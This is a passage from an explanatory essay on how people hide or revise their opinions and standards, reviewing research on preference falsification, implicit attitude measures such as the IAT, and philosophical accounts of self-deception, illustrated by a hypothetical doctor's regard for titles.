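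Under threshold voting, students voted much as they did anonymously, and a third of them still had their votes revealed. The median opponent of the proposal wanted 75% of voters to agree with them before their own vote was revealed, whereas the median supporter wanted 45%. Kuran assumed that people have thresholds, and these students stated theirs, but their thresholds were for disclosing a vote rather than changing it.

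The size of the Berkeley effect cannot be generalized to public opinion as a whole. Each group had only about 100 students, liberals outnumbered conservatives by ten to one, and the researchers chose the issue partly because earlier work had found strong social pressure around it.

Even on a sensitive issue, the penalty for speaking depends on the motive listeners suspect. Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, argues that people care about one another's opinions because opinions are evidence of values. Someone might oppose affirmative action because of racism or because they believe minorities no longer suffer discrimination, and listeners cannot easily tell which. A respectable explanation should therefore make an unpopular opinion safer to voice. *Justifying Dissent* (2023) reports experiments in which people were 11 percentage points more likely to post a dissenting tweet when its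 wording gave them a "social cover". The cover made no difference to tweets about less stigmatised causes. The doctor might likewise have asked for the titled post at the open meeting if she could have mentioned its research budget.

### Estimating what people hide

Researchers can also estimate hidden opinion with a list experiment, in which respondents read several statements and report only how many they agree with. Half of them, chosen at random, see one extra, sensitive statement. Because respondents give only a count, nobody has to admit to agreeing with it. If the average count is 1.6 on the short list and 1.9 on the long one, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

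This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If 1,000 people answer a direct question and 30% say yes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the same 1,000 people take part in a list experiment and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin is about 12 points. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about 19 times as many people. The method also gives estimates only for groups, so it could not show what the doctor thinks.

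The think tank Populace and the polling company YouGov used list experiments in a 2024 survey of 19,879 Americans. According to Axios' *America's secret opinions*, 37% said openly that the country was mostly fair, but only 7% agreed privately. Among Democrats, 36% said openly that they trusted the government to tell the truth, and 5% agreed privately. Among Republicans, 85% openly supported closing the border with Mexico, compared with 68% privately.

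These gaps are large enough to raise some doubt about the method. Wherever Axios gives both figures, private agreement is lower, whether the statement appeals to the left or the right. Social pressure could explain that, but so could respondents who count carelessly and miss items on the longer list.

Under authoritarian rule, people may not believe any promise of anonymity. Researchers studying such regimes often compare answers to sensitive and harmless questions and treat a gap as a sign of falsification, but they rely on their own judgment to decide which questions are sensitive. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, propose using latent profile analysis, a statistical technique that groups respondents by their whole pattern of answers. They aim to distinguish true supporters of a regime, candid non-supporters and people who falsify their answers,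 and they demonstrate the method on simulated data and two real surveys, including the Chinese General Social Survey.

The technique makes the choice of questions less arbitrary, but a pattern of answers cannot prove that someone is lying. A man who praises the national government and complains about his local hospital may mean both. Baik and Shen say their evidence shows only the "potential existence" of falsification.

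A much simpler approach is to ask people whether they falsify their views. In a widely quoted result, 88% of students said they had at some point pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. Forest Romm and Kevin Waldman reported the figure in an opinion piece for The Hill, according to Fox News. It is based on 1,452 confidential interviews at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan between 2023 and 2025.

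The interviewers asked whether students had ever pretended, so a student who once nodded along in a seminar counts the same as one who lies every week. They also asked about pretending in only one direction. Although the interviews were confidential, if students readily say what their listeners want to hear, some may have answered yes because they guessed the interviewer expected it.

The 88% figure is compatible with Braghieri's small average shift, because most students could have pretended at some time while few do so on any given question. But the figure does not measure how much of what students say in public is false. The randomised experiments are a better guide, since they measure how much answering in public changes what students say and do not depend on students' memories of their own insincerity.

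### Whether anonymity reveals a standing standard

Kuran defines a private preference as whatever someone would say without social pressure, so an anonymous answer reveals it almost automatically. The preference need not have existed before the question. A student who makes up her mind while reading a survey has a private preference, and so does one who judges by a different standard whenever she is alone. Anonymity also doesn't remove every audience, since a respondent may still want to please the researcher or think well of herself.

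Braghieri's results count against the idea that students formed their private answers on the spot. Those answers fitted the donations students had promised before they saw the survey. In the first wave, students also received an anonymous petition on sexual harassment training about two weeks after the survey. Taken together, party, donations and petition signatures were more closely related to students' private answers than to their public ones.

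But the students made those donations and signed that petition in private too. Someone with context-bound standards, who sincerely applies one standard when alone and another among classmates, could produce the same results. Stronger evidence would be a student's private answers predicting what she does in front of classmates when she has something to lose by it.

The Berkeley thresholds are better evidence of concealment. Students setting them had to consider both their private vote and its possible audience at once. Opponents demanded much more agreement than supporters did before they would put their names to their vote, as people would if they knew their view and expected to suffer for expressing it. If they had sincerely changed their standard whenever they imagined an audience, they would have had little reason to protect the vote they had just cast.

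Braghieri and colleagues suggest another motive: broad agreement reassures voters that they are right. Some opponents may have set high thresholds because they were unsure they were right, perhaps after months among people who disagreed with them. An experimenter could separate doubt from fear by asking students, before they chose a threshold, how confident they were in their view.

The comparison between anonymous and public conditions is also limited because different students took part in each. Because the students were randomly assigned, we can conclude that publicity changed the results, but we can't tell which students would have answered differently in the other condition. The doctor's case is easier to interpret in one respect, because her colleagues saw her choose at the meeting and a ballot paper records what she did the following year. To learn whether she was concealing a standard,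 her colleagues would still need to know whether she understood her own motive at the meeting.

### When the public view becomes the private one

People who profess a view for years may come to hold it. The simplified model shows why they might be tempted to believe it. When 80% of the public supports A, a person who falsely professes support gets 8 − 4 = 4. If she came to believe in A, she could say the same words and get 8.

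People cannot adopt a belief just because it would benefit them, but Golman argues that they can reason their way towards it if they find enough justification. His example is American support for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Opposing the war could look unpatriotic, so people had a motive to believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and to dismiss anyone who doubted it. If Golman is right, social pressure can change what people privately think about the facts, and a later anonymous poll would reveal no hidden disagreement.

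Private views can also change without any wish to conform. Rasmusen asks what happens if people learn their own preferences from others, as when diners in a Korean restaurant let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgment. Similarly, someone who hears only praise for A may reasonably conclude that A is better. When most of that praise is insincere, people who falsify their preferences mislead one another about A's merits as well as its popularity.

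Some experimental evidence supports private change, since the opinion shifts that McFarland, Ross and Conway studied persisted in private. But each was a single shift over a short period. Golman offers a theory rather than a measurement, Duffy and Lafky fixed their students' preferences by design, and Braghieri did not follow students to see whether those who inflated their answers came to believe them. To show how often falsification turns into conviction, a study would need to follow the same people for years and question them both publicly and anonymously.

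If it happened to the doctor, she might tell her colleagues that prestige does not matter to her and mean it. She would no longer be hiding a standard, though she might still tick the box for the titled post at the end of a night shift.

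## Whether an old evaluation survives beneath a new one

If the doctor has sincerely stopped caring about titles but still reaches for the titled post when she is exhausted, her old evaluation may never have gone away. In 2000 the psychologists Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed that a new attitude, meaning an evaluation of a person, thing or idea, can override an old one without erasing it. The person would then have dual attitudes: an implicit one that comes to mind automatically and an explicit one that takes more effort to retrieve. Most theories had assumed that a new attitude replaces the old one.

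According to the theory, a doctor who grew up admiring titles still reacts to them with admiration first. If she has enough time, energy and motivation to retrieve her newer attitude, she expresses it. Otherwise she expresses the older one. Even after she retrieves the newer attitude, the older one can affect responses she can't control or doesn't think of as expressing an opinion, such as how attentively she listens to a professor. The newer, explicit attitude can change quickly, but the older, implicit one changes slowly, like a habit.

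Wilson and his colleagues distinguished four kinds of dual attitude, which differ in how aware people are of the older attitude and how hard they must work to hold it back.

| Kind | Awareness of the older attitude | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | None, because the attitude is threatening | A motive to keep it out of awareness |
| Independent systems | None, though the person has no motive to avoid it | Nothing; the two attitudes guide different responses |
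| Motivated overriding | Full; the person considers it wrong or unwanted | Deliberate effort |
| Automatic overriding | None while the newer attitude is active | The newer attitude, with little or no effort |

If the doctor notices that a title has impressed her and reprimands herself, she is engaged in motivated overriding, and a night shift should weaken her control. The theory allows for so many kinds that it fits both a doctor who admits to the old attitude and one who denies it. It doesn't fit a doctor whose old attitude has disappeared, so the best test is whether she still has it.

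### Measuring an evaluation without asking for it

Asking the doctor won't settle this, because she would report her newer attitude. Psychologists therefore use implicit measures, which infer a person's evaluation without asking them to describe it, usually from the speed or accuracy of their responses to another task.

The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In one version, participants use two keys to sort words on a screen as fast as possible. At first one key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the other is for insects and unpleasant words. Later the flowers and insects swap keys, so that "tulip" shares a key with "devil". Most people are slower after the swap, and researchers infer that these people evaluate flowers more favourably than insects.

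The score is the difference between the average response times, divided by the standard deviation of all the person's times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds with the first arrangement and 850 with the second, with a standard deviation of 300, would score 150/300 = 0.5. Because the test compares two categories, this score cannot distinguish a person who loves flowers from one who hates insects.

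The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) relies on participants' ratings rather than their sorting speed. Participants see a picture for less than a tenth of a second, then an abstract painting, and say whether the painting is pleasant. They are told to ignore the picture, but they tend to rate the painting higher when they like the picture.

### Preferences that changed in words only

In an early experiment reported in 1998, Richard Petty and Blair Jarvis used conditioning to make participants prefer one photographed face, say Eddie's, to another, Phil's. The researchers then led some participants to believe that they shared more opinions with Phil. Only the shared opinions affected how participants rated the two men, but the earlier conditioning still had an effect on a reaction-time measure.

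Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, studied how implicit preferences form and whether they reverse. They invented two peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites, so that participants would have no earlier opinions of them and little reason to hide their current ones. Some participants read a graphic story in which one people massacred the other. Others saw flattering words paired with one group and damning words with the other, 240 times. A third set of participants were only told to suppose that one group was good and the other bad. All three methods produced a preference on the IAT, and supposing worked about as well as the other two.

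Reversing a preference was harder. At Yale, the experimenter told half the participants that a programming error had swapped the two groups' descriptions, and asked them to repeat the tasks assuming the opposite of what they had learned. Their ratings reversed, but their IAT scores still favoured the group the original descriptions had praised.

These participants may have reversed their ratings only to oblige the experimenter, so the next experiment, in Würzburg, gave participants a reason to change their minds. Some students read a long sequel in which the aggressors overthrew their dictators and tried to make amends, while the victims turned to terrorism. Others only had to suppose that the groups had exchanged characters, and were briefly told how. Again, the ratings reversed but the IAT preferences did not. Gregg and his colleagues wrote that implicit attitudes, like credit card debt,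 are easier to acquire than to get rid of.

Each of these two experiments had only 48 participants, split across two or three conditions. The samples were large enough to show that IAT preferences did not reverse as the ratings did, but too small to show that they stayed the same. In Würzburg, the implicit preference shrank among students who only supposed that the groups had changed, but not among those who read the detailed sequel. The researchers had no ready explanation for this difference.

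### A stored value and a recalculated one

Theories of learning offer a more precise account of how an old evaluation could outlast the reasons for it. Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, drew on two methods of learning from rewards. A model-free learner keeps a single number for each option and adjusts it after trying that option:

V ← V + α(r − V)

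Here V is the option's stored, or cached, value, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, a first reward of 1 raises V to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. After n such rewards, V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.88 when n is 20.

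A model-based learner remembers what leads to what and works out the value when it is needed. In the experiment, choosing a member of one invented group, the Laapians, might always lead to a horizontal bar on the screen, and the horizontal bar to a win. The value of choosing a Laapian is then

V = P(horizontal | Laapian) × R(horizontal) + P(vertical | Laapian) × R(vertical),

where P is the probability of seeing each bar after choosing a Laapian and R is the reward that follows that bar. If Laapians always lead to the horizontal bar and it pays 1, the value is 1.

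Suppose someone tells the player that horizontal bars now lose a point. R(horizontal) becomes −1, so the recalculated value immediately falls from 1 to −1. The cached value stays at 0.88 because the player has not chosen a Laapian since the change, so there has been no new reward with which to update it.

| | After 20 wins | After hearing of the change | After 6 losses | After 20 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
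| Cached value | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| Recalculated value | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Kurdi and his colleagues tested which kind of value shows up on the IAT. Participants first made 20 choices between Laapians and another group, the Niffians, winning or losing five points each time. In the crucial condition, they then watched the bars lead to the opposite outcomes, without seeing either group or choosing anything. When they were asked to choose the group that would win them points, many switched, but IAT scores in this condition hardly differed from those of people who had seen no reversal. Across three studies with 2,354 participants, the effect of the reversal was 0.87 standard deviations on choices and 0.03 on the IAT.

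In another condition, participants made a second round of choices and experienced the reversed outcomes themselves. Their IAT scores did change, which ruled out the possibility that first impressions cannot change. The result fits the table, in which hearing about losses does not change the cached value but experiencing them lowers it.

On this account, however, the old evaluation lasts only until new experience has updated it. A cached value is a single number, so once losses have pushed it down to −0.77, no record remains that it was ever 0.88. Wilson and his colleagues made the stronger claim that the old attitude stays in memory after a new one has formed. An IAT given a few minutes after the change cannot distinguish an old attitude that stays in memory from a cached value that has not yet been fully updated.

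The experiment itself also had a flaw, which one of its designers helped to find. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, repeated it and again found no change on the IAT. This time they also asked participants how warmly they felt towards each group and how moral it was. Participants thought the group that had originally brought gains was morally better, and they still preferred it after the reversal. They had apparently seen its members as generous, and a change made without the group's knowledge gave them no reason to think otherwise.

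When people were asked directly which group they liked, their answers agreed with their IAT scores, which removes much of the apparent conflict between explicit and implicit evaluations. The earlier study had counted the choice of a group as an explicit evaluation, but the instructions were to choose whichever group would win points. A person can know that choosing the Niffians now wins more points and still like the Laapians more.

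To prevent moral judgments, Melnikoff and Kurdi replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. Players fueled a machine with one or the other to dispense food or water, trying to fatten a piglet for a contest. Some then learned that food and water had swapped their effects. Others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Either change made the previously worse fuel the better one, but players could not use either fuel again before the tests.

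If implicit preferences followed the model-free rule, they should not have changed. But the average IAT score was 0.38 among players who had learned of no change and 0.21 or 0.22 among those who had learned of one. In a further experiment with the AMP, the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. Players in that experiment still said they preferred the original fuel, though less strongly than before. If anything, the old evaluation persisted in what players said and not in their automatic responses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had dual attitudes.

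Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest that people may update cached values by imagining outcomes. If imagined losses work like real ones, six of them would reduce the value in the table to zero without the player making a choice. The doctor could then gradually weaken her admiration for titles partly by imagining how the titled post would affect her evenings.

### When implicit impressions change and stay changed

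In other studies, participants get stronger reasons to change their minds. They might learn many pleasant things about a man named Bob, and then that he recently mutilated a helpless animal. This one fact can turn their implicit evaluation of Bob from positive to negative. It is diagnostic, meaning that it reveals a lot about his character, unlike a forgotten birthday.

Many interventions alter IAT scores for only hours or days, but changes in implicit impressions can last for weeks or months when the new evidence is both diagnostic and believable. Cone, Flaharty and Ferguson (2021) found this in *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People*, which reports three studies that followed between 341 and 396 people each over days, weeks and months. The finding applied to impressions of familiar people as well as of strangers whom participants had met only in the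 laboratory.

Even after a lasting change, an old evaluation could remain and return with the right cue. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* comes closest to a direct test of this, with ten experiments and 3,103 participants. The researchers made people dislike an unfamiliar person, then gave them information that reinterpreted or replaced what they had learned. Implicit evaluations, measured by the AMP, turned from negative to positive and were just as positive two days later.

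After the two days, some participants received unrelated negative information, and their implicit evaluations became negative again. This doesn't show that the old dislike resurfaced, because people who had learned only good things about the person, or nothing at all, became just as negative after the same procedure. If the original dislike had survived, the participants who had formed it should have reacted more strongly than the others.

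The implicit preferences in the Niffite experiments may have been so hard to change partly because the new information didn't contradict the old. The Würzburg sequel said that the aggressors had reformed, but they had still carried out a massacre. A reader could believe this and still dislike them somewhat, as one might dislike a reformed murderer. In a follow-up to those experiments, *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People, Some of the Time*, participants needed an opportunity to reassess the original evidence before they revised their implicit evaluations. That opportunity mattered less for their explicit ones. Participants with a strong need for order and structure also formed more extreme implicit preferences and were less likely to revise them.

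The form of the message may matter too. Gregg and colleagues cite an experiment by Foroni and Mayr in which a story set after an apocalypse, with radioactive flowers and nutritious insects, weakened people's implicit preference for flowers. Simply telling people to believe that flowers were harmful and insects beneficial had no effect. The Yale students had received little more than such an instruction. But in Würzburg, only the students told to suppose a change showed any weakening, so the evidence conflicts.

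Attitudes to real social groups have a longer history and seem harder to move. In 2001 Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald reported that looking at admired Black Americans and notorious white Americans greatly reduced implicit preferences for white people. In *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (2024), Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues found no such change in two close replications, but the effect returned when they drew participants' attention to the pattern of good Black and bad white examples. Dasgupta worked on both projects. The later one had 6,953 participants across seven experiments, while the part of the original that it repeated had 33.

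These researchers note that even when implicit racial evaluations change, the attitude itself may have changed, or the test may only be bringing different memories to mind. It is similarly unclear why some evaluations resist change. A preference that returns the next day may have survived intact, or people may have relearned it at home from the same newspapers, neighbours and jokes that first taught it to them. The doctor works in a hospital where people stand up when the professor comes in, so her reaction to titles may be an old evaluation she never lost or one she relearns each day at work.

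### Theories without a separate old attitude

Three other theories explain why quick and considered responses differ without assuming that the doctor stores separate implicit and explicit attitudes. Fazio and Olson's MODE model requires only one stored evaluation. A title activates the doctor's admiration, and if she has the motivation and opportunity, she corrects for it before she answers. Her statement that titles don't matter results from this correction.

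In Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol's meta-cognitive model, a person keeps the old evaluation but labels it as wrong. A former smoker may have a single set of associations that links smoking with both "good" and "bad", with "good" labeled as wrong. When he has time, he uses the label to reject the pleasant association, but when he is hurried, he may fail to retrieve the label and feel drawn both ways.

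In the associative–propositional model of Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen, a title activates associations in the doctor's mind whether or not she thinks they are accurate. She then turns her gut reaction into a proposition, such as "titles are good", and checks it against her other beliefs. She reports the proposition if it fits and rejects it if it conflicts with something she believes more firmly. Her explicit attitude results from this check, so it is closer to a judgment made on the spot than to a stored opinion.

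Tiring the doctor out would not tell us which theory is right, because all four allow that she may lean towards titles when she is tired. A better experiment would separate them by their different predictions:

- If the old evaluation is still stored, a reminder should bring it back more strongly in people who once held it than in people who never did.
- If both evaluations are stored together and one is labelled as false, as the meta-cognitive model holds, a hurried person should respond quickly to good and bad words alike. Under dual attitudes, the older evaluation should dominate. An experimenter would have to measure favourable and unfavourable reactions separately, which the standard IAT doesn't do.
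- If people only correct a single evaluation, as in MODE, their quick and considered responses should agree when they have no motive to make a correction.
- If people check gut reactions against their beliefs, asking them to trust their gut should bring what they say closer to their implicit responses. Merely denying an association ("titles are not good") should also weaken it less than learning a new one ("titles are a nuisance").

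The experiments on returning dislike made the first comparison and found no sign of a surviving evaluation. This is evidence that the old attitude isn't stored, either separately or with a label, at least when it was learned in a laboratory a few days earlier. The Niffite experiments come close to the third comparison, because participants had no reputation to protect when rating Niffites. But they don't refute MODE, because participants who had just heard that the groups had changed places had a good motive to correct their ratings.

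No one has yet made all these comparisons in the same people with an evaluation that lasted for years before it changed. For now, we can say only that quick responses sometimes lag behind considered ones, and that dual attitudes are one possible reason.

### What implicit measures measure

All of this evidence depends on what an IAT score represents, which psychologists still dispute. The first problem is the word "implicit". In a 2020 review, Olivier Corneille and Mandy Hütter showed that researchers use it to mean indirectly measured, automatic, unconscious or learned by association, often without saying which, and recommended that they stop using it. A person who fears spiders can react to them automatically and be well aware of the reaction, and an indirect measure can pick up an opinion that someone would happily state.

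Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues keep the term "implicit evaluation" but define it as whatever the test measures. They sensibly do not assume that people have a separate implicit attitude in memory. Under this definition, a difference between an IAT score and a questionnaire answer does not by itself show that a person has two attitudes.

Researchers have disagreed about how much these measures add to what people say about themselves. Some of them designed a study together, which Axt and colleagues (2026) published as *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. They gave 2,114 white Americans four indirect measures of racial attitudes, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks in which people could discriminate, such as deciding how far to trust a partner with money. After correction for measurement error, self-reports explained about 45%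 of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%.

Ulrich Schimmack, a longstanding critic of the IAT, disputed even this modest result when the study appeared as a preprint in 2025. In *Willful Incompetence*, a post on his blog Replication Index, he argued that two of the indirect measures agreed largely because both were versions of the IAT. He compared them to two thermometers left in the sun, which agree with each other without giving the right temperature. The race IAT's correlations with the four discrimination tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, no better than the AMP's. When Schimmack allowed for the similarity between the two IATs, what the indirect measures shared correlated at about 0.8 with self-reported attitudes. The correlation in the published model was 0.41, according to Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To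 Fail?* (2025).

A correlation of 0.41 is consistent with dual attitudes, because people's automatic evaluations could often differ from their stated ones. If the correlation is 0.8, the indirect measures are mostly a noisy way of finding out what people would have said anyway.

Another critic, Feraco (2025), explained in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* how the extra 2.5% could arise if people had only one racial attitude. Feraco simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude, which a questionnaire and an indirect test each measured with some error. Both measures helped to predict behaviour because combining two imprecise measurements of the same attitude gives a better estimate of it, just as averaging the readings of two bathroom scales gives a better estimate of a person's weight.

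When Feraco then added a general racial attitude to the model of Axt and colleagues' data, the separate contribution of the indirect measures was no longer statistically significant. That result deserves caution because the code he posted has eight unknown quantities connecting the attitudes and behaviour but only six variances and covariances to estimate them from, so without further constraints many different answers would fit equally well. His simulation does not have this problem, and it is enough to show that the 2.5% isn't proof of a second attitude.

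Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) note in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat Stereotypes* that three prominent indirect measures often correspond rather poorly. A person could therefore appear to have a surviving prejudice on one test and not on another. If the measures all detected the same hidden evaluation, they should agree.

These criticisms weaken claims about individuals more than they weaken the experiments on attitude change. When researchers randomly assign hundreds of people to hear new evidence or not, errors in individual scores largely average out, and a difference between the groups still means that the evidence had an effect. Nobody could diagnose the doctor this way, because an IAT score showing a preference for titles might reflect an old evaluation, her current opinion, or her knowledge that other people admire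 titles.

### A standard or only a reaction

If a better test showed that the doctor still has a favourable first reaction to titles, she would have an old evaluation of titles but not necessarily an old standard, since she might not judge herself or anyone else by it. None of the experiments on Niffites, Laapians or pinecones had people judge themselves by any standard.

The nearest evidence concerns self-esteem. Gregg and colleagues describe a 1999 study by John Hetts and others of East Asian immigrants to the United States, in which self-esteem was higher in some generations than in others, and the rise appeared on questionnaires before it appeared on reaction-time measures. This suggests that automatic feelings about oneself can lag behind explicit ones, although the study compared different people instead of following the same people over time. It also did not establish which standards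 people used to evaluate themselves.

A man who left a strict church twenty years ago may still enjoy organ music. He may also still feel guilty when he works on a Sunday, even though he would say, however long he thought about it, that there is nothing wrong with it. His enjoyment of the music is only a reaction, but when he feels guilty he is judging himself by the church's rule. The rule is therefore still one of his standards in at least a limited sense, whether or not it belongs to his real self. It persists even though he rejects its authority, and it may not guide anything else he does.

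Researchers could look for this kind of survival directly by comparing people who sincerely gave up a standard years ago with people who never held it. They could put both groups in situations that violate the old standard, with and without time to reflect, and record guilt, shame and attempts to make amends as well as reaction times. If the doctor had given up her parents' ranking of people by title, her reaction to a younger colleague with a grander title might show whether the old standard survives. Brief admiration would show only that she still responds to titles, while feeling smaller would mean she still measures herself by them.

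## Hiding a standard from oneself

A doctor who feels smaller beside a younger colleague with a grander title can admit to herself that the title bothers her or blame the feeling on a long week. If she thinks vain doctors are bad doctors, she has a motive to blame the week. If she does, she won't know what she is hiding, unlike people who falsify their preferences. Philosophers have long found it puzzling that people could hide things from themselves.

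### Two paradoxes

In an ordinary lie, the liar knows the truth and intends to mislead, and the victim believes the lie because she is unaware of that intention. Philosophers traditionally treated self-deception as a lie in which one person plays both roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow from this view.

The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. The doctor believes, as the liar, that she measures herself by titles and, as the victim, that she doesn't. People can hold contradictory beliefs if they never put them together, like someone who believes both that she has a meeting on Tuesday and that she is free all that day. But the doctor is supposed to be deceiving herself because she knows the truth, so she can't merely have failed to connect the two beliefs.

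The dynamic paradox concerns the process of hiding a standard from oneself. The doctor has to carry out a plan that works only if she doesn't know about it. Similarly, a man who sets his watch ten minutes fast to trick himself into being punctual soon learns to subtract ten minutes.

Some cases of self-deception avoid both paradoxes because they take a long time, though a few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. An official who has broken the law might destroy the records and write false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent, without ever having held both beliefs at once. Most self-deception is faster. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of an academic who reads accurate criticisms of her article in a rejection letter and remains convinced, as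 she reads, that the article is good.

### A divided mind or a biased one

Donald Davidson and David Pears answered the paradoxes by dividing the mind. Davidson needed only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. A Nazi official, for example, recognises that his work implicates him in serious evil, and this recognition motivates him to believe that it doesn't. The boundary keeps the recognition apart from the belief it produced. Pears went further and treated the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency. Critics object that these divisions aren't needed to explain anything else people do.

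Mele gives a simpler answer, which drops both the intention to deceive and the contradictory belief and leaves a false belief that results from motivated bias. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allison badly wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties. This desire leads her to misread the evidence and conclude that her daughter has no such difficulties, although her evidence favours the opposite conclusion. No part of Allison needs to know the truth for this to happen. Mele later added that such a person consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she mistakes her biased reasoning for a proper inquiry.

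A desire doesn't always bias belief, however, and Mele explains the difference by the cost of being wrong. Josh loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its producer does not exploit farmers. Let t be the probability that it does. If Josh wrongly believes the chocolate is untainted, the mistake costs him A, and if he wrongly believes it is tainted, the mistake costs him B. In a simple version of the idea, he minimises his expected cost by believing the chocolate is untainted as long as

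t × A < (1 − t) × B, which means t < B / (A + B).

Suppose that giving up the chocolate for nothing would be nine times as bad for him as unknowingly eating chocolate tainted by exploitation. He then believes it is untainted until the probability of exploitation passes 90%. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he could lose his credibility by making the second mistake. If that made the two mistakes equally bad for him, the threshold would fall to 50%, although he would want the chocolate to be untainted as much as before. He need not calculate this, or know that he is demanding more evidence for one conclusion than for the other.

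The doctor is in a similar position. It would be painful for her to believe wrongly that she is vain, but mistakenly thinking she is modest will do her little harm unless someone publishes the ballots.

Some self-deceivers behave as though they know the truth. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher and ignores an email headed "your class performance". She dreads opening it. Some philosophers conclude that she believes she is failing. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to explain her behaviour, since a student who thought she might be failing would also have a reason to leave the email unopened.

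The ordinary meaning of "self-deception" will not settle this dispute. In *Self-Deception*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025) report experiments in which participants treated an intention, a change of belief and a motive as each sufficient for self-deception, but none of them as necessary.

The puzzle is easier than it looks for standards, because a standard is not a belief. The doctor can measure herself by titles while holding only one belief on the subject, the false belief that she doesn't. That belief contradicts her conduct but not another of her beliefs. If her mind is divided in the way Davidson describes, she could also know about the standard in one part of her mind while holding the false belief in another.

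But if Mele is right, people can deceive themselves without having any hidden standard. Allison's false belief comes from an ordinary wish. The doctor's denial could come from the standard she professes, because she would have no reason to deceive herself about vanity unless she thought less of vain people. Her self-deception would then be evidence that her public standard is sincere, but it wouldn't show whether she is denying another standard or only a want.

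### Whether people believe their own flattery

Greenwald and Breckler proposed four tests of whether people believe the flattering things they say about themselves, and found evidence for sincere belief on all four.

In several studies, people kept flattering themselves when nobody could see their answers, which suggests they don't do it only to impress others. People usually take credit for success and blame failure on bad luck or a difficult task. One 1982 experiment found this bias only when participants answered privately, and they were modest in public. Another study, about why people had helped someone, found roughly equal bias in public and in private.

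The second test used the bogus pipeline, a fake lie detector. An experimenter attaches electrodes to participants and convinces them that the machine can detect false answers. In 1981 Marc Riess and colleagues told some students that they had done well on a supposed test of social intelligence, told others that they had done badly, and asked them all to explain their results. Some students thought the machine was reliable, some thought it was unreliable, and some had heard nothing about it. In all three groups, students who were told they had done well credited mainly their ability and effort, while those who were told they had done badly blamed mainly the task or luck.

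This result is informative because the bogus pipeline does change people's answers. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people attached to the machine gave less socially desirable answers on average. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, who examined whether the procedure makes people's reports of their own smoking more accurate, found that more people described themselves as frequent smokers under it. The device can therefore get people to admit what they know to be true, yet it did not remove the students' flattering explanations. Those explanations may have been somewhat weaker under the reliable machine, but many of the students apparently believed them.

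The third test was speed, on the assumption that inventing a lie takes time. Breckler and Greenwald had found that people make favourable judgments about themselves faster than unfavourable ones. Speed is the weakest of the four tests because people can tell a well-rehearsed lie quickly.

The last test was whether people act on what they say. People with high self-esteem persist longer at difficult tasks, as they would if they expected to succeed. But they might persist because they enjoy difficult tasks, so risking money on one's own success is better evidence. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who ignores the signs that her company will fail and takes out a loan because she believes things are picking up. Someone who only wanted to look confident would not do that unless looking confident was worth more to them than the loan.

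Together these tests make it likely that much self-flattery is sincere. But they concern people's beliefs about how well they meet a standard, not about which standard they use. For example, a student who wrongly credits her ability for a good result would readily admit that she is judging herself by success.

Researchers who use questionnaires also have to separate sincere from insincere self-flattery. In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable answers into impression management, a deliberate attempt to look good to an audience, and self-deception, in which respondents believe their overly favourable answers. He found that impression management increased more than self-deception when people answered publicly instead of anonymously.

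His distinction matches the one between a concealed standard and an unacknowledged one. But a questionnaire alone cannot show that people are deceiving themselves, because their favourable answers may be true. For example, someone who scores high on a scale by agreeing that she never swears may be describing herself accurately.

### A coin that nearly always came up right

The result of a coin toss is easy to check, unlike a belief about one's ability. Daniel Batson and colleagues used a coin toss to study people who want to seem moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In each of the three studies in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), participants had to divide two tasks, one that offered a reward and one that was dull, between themselves and another person.

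In the first study, the experimenters didn't mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this had been moral. In the second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. With honest flips, nine or more wins out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). If five of the ten lost the toss, as we would expect on average, four of those five ignored the result.

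In the third study, participants were significantly more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task.

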